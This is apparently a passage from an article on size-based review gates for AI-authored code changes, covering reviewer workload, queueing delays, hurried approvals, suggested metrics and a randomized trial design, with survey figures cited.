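None of these rules depends on the size of a change. The sign-off rule, as reported, would have depended on the author's seniority, so it would have held a two-line edit by a junior engineer but not a 5,000-line edit by a senior one.

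A sign-off rule can also create a lot of work for senior engineers. Among developers with known roles at the company that He and colleagues studied, 181 were senior engineers or above, outside management, and 163 were below that level. If those 163 each opened 44 pull requests a month and 90 percent were AI-authored, as in April 2026, each of the 181 would have to approve about 36 a month on average, or nearly two every working day, in addition to reviewing one another's changes.

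Amazon's account of its one AI-related incident also shows the limits of any rule based on who wrote the code. If the engineer acted on bad advice without having an agent write anything, a gate for agent-authored changes would not have applied. A gate for all authors might have applied, but only if the mistake was a code change over the limit. Even then, an independent reviewer could have trusted the same outdated wiki.

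### What a hold costs authors and reviewers

Delay is the most obvious drawback of holding a change. Other people's changes keep merging in the meantime, so a conflict becomes more likely, and resolving it makes any earlier approval out of date. The author also moves on to other work and has to recall the details when comments arrive two days later. With an agent, that other work may be another large change for the same reviewers.

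Average waiting times can understate how long a large change waits, because many reviewers avoid the changes that a size gate sends them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Fifty-one percent said they put off or skip AI-authored pull requests that are very large and not clearly divided, and 65 percent said the same of those with vague descriptions. Thirteen percent review AI-authored work last. The respondents are probably the same people surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

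Harmless changes may wait longest. Rahman and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a pull request without further explanation if its tests passed. For a rewrite meant to leave the product's behaviour unchanged, 52 percent would probably accept a person's version, but only 20 percent would accept an AI's. The real gap may be smaller because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation. Still, a reviewer who distrusts an AI's renaming of a function across 100 files may spend an afternoon confirming that the product behaves as before.

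Seventy-eight percent of respondents also reported having more to review since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, and 58 percent called the increase moderate or significant. These figures reflect respondents' impressions. The researchers also recruited many of them from active public projects, where strangers can submit as much as they like, whereas a company can tell its own developers to stop.

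A long queue can also change what reviewers write. Of the 195 people who gave a usable answer about communication, 28 percent described blunter or less educational reviews of AI-authored work. One had stopped writing long explanations for pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. This saves time, and an agent doesn't need encouragement. But if the developer who prompted the agent is a beginner, a checklist teaches them less than the explanations reviewers used to write.

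Evidence of fatigue is weaker. In He and colleagues' study, the share of developers' recorded activity outside their normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. That suggests a longer working day, but the figure overstates the change in hours because every extra pull request leaves a timestamp. The researchers didn't measure how tired reviewers were or whether they missed more faults late in the day.

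Under these conditions, people look for exceptions. A company that counts merged pull requests makes this worse. A held change adds nothing to its author's total, so the author has a reason to ask for an exception. Reviewing adds nothing to the reviewer's total either, which gives the reviewer a reason to approve quickly.

### How a gate can make review worse

A team can often tell in advance that it is heading for trouble. Suppose its reviewers can complete 50 reviews a week from a shared queue. In the simplest standard model of a queue, held changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. If *m* is the number of reviews the team can complete each week and *h* is the number of new holds, the average time from hold to finished review is

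> 1 ÷ (*m* − *h*) weeks

| New holds per week | Average time to finish a review, in working days |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 1 |
| 48 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 5 |
| 60 | Keeps rising, as the backlog grows by about 10 changes a week |

Going from 40 holds to 45 adds half a day of delay, but going from 48 to 49 adds two and a half days. Real reviewers are less predictable, because they can work late or drop other tasks for a week. Still, the pattern shows why a team that plans to use every spare hour of its reviewers' time will see long delays before it runs out of capacity.

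Lowering the size limit can mean reviewers catch fewer faults, if they hurry to keep the queue short. Suppose the gate holds 50 changes a week, 4 percent have a serious fault, and reviewers catch half of those, or one faulty change a week. The team then lowers the limit, which adds 25 smaller changes a week, of which 1 percent are faulty. The queue now contains 2.25 faulty changes a week instead of 2, but reviewers have only two-thirds as long for each change.

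If reviewers now catch 30 percent of the faults, they stop about 0.7 faulty changes a week, fewer than before the team lowered the limit. The lower limit helps only if reviewers still catch more than about 44 percent. These numbers are invented, but the changes added by the lower limit are smaller and contribute few faults, while hurrying affects every review, including those of the most dangerous changes.

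Unlike a long queue, a hurried approval resets the running total of unreviewed lines and leaves a record that looks like an independent review. Other people rely on that review, so the author may test less carefully, and the engineer on call may assume that somebody else understands the code.

A better approach is to limit how many held changes each developer can have open. At the limit, a developer has to split, withdraw or finish one before their agents submit more. Some of the reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed proposed similar limits on AI-authored submissions. The limit makes developers wait while they can still change the plan, without taking up reviewers' attention. If useful work still backs up, the team needs a higher limit, more reviewers or easier ways to verify routine changes.

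### Measuring whether the gate works

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, and tracking the code that people no longer read. They point out that common measures of software delivery, including those of DORA, a Google research programme, assume that people write the code. Those measures can improve while human review disappears, as the merged pull request count did in their study.

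A team that runs a gate should watch the held changes separately from all the others:

| Measure | Warning sign | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Held changes still waiting at the end of each week | The number keeps growing | A holiday or a single large project |
| Time that the slowest tenth of held changes wait | It rises while the overall average falls | A few changes that nobody needs urgently |
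| Lines approved per hour of reading | Well above 500 | Much of the text needs little reading |
| Share of held changes with only a silent approval | It rises as the queue grows | Reviewers discuss the code in person |
| Share of held changes that reviewers alter or reject | Close to zero | Authors have started submitting better code |
| Planted faults that reviewers catch | The share falls when holds increase | The new faults are harder to spot |
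| Exemptions and overrides as a share of holds | It keeps rising | The size measure counts text nobody needs to read |
| Verified fixes and incidents per 1,000 merged changes | No lower for changes that went through a hold | The held changes were riskier to begin with |

No single row is enough to judge the gate. If reviewers alter 2 percent of held changes, for example, the gate may be delaying 98 harmless changes for every two it improves. But the delay may be worth it if one of those two would have leaked customer data, so the team should look at what reviewers changed as well as how often.

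The last row matters most and is the hardest to interpret. Comparing held changes with those that passed will make the gate look bad, because the gate is designed to hold larger changes. Comparing changes just above the limit with those just below seems fairer, since a 510-line change should be much like a 490-line one. This comparison can still be biased, because some authors trim their changes to get under the limit, and careful authors may be more likely to do so.

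A randomized trial avoids both problems. The team could choose ordinary changes that it currently lets through unread, such as those between 300 and 500 lines, and hold a random half of them for independent review. It would count the verified fixes and incidents in each half over the next 30 days, along with the hours of review and delay. If 4.5 percent of unreviewed changes need a fix and review would halve that, the trial would need about 1,000 changes in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

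A team with 25 such changes a week would take a year and a half to collect enough for this trial, and its agents would probably have changed by then. Only a large company can run the trial quickly, and even it would need far more changes to learn anything about rare incidents. A smaller team can plant ten known faults in changes of different sizes each quarter and see how many its reviewers catch, as long as somebody removes the faults before anything merges.
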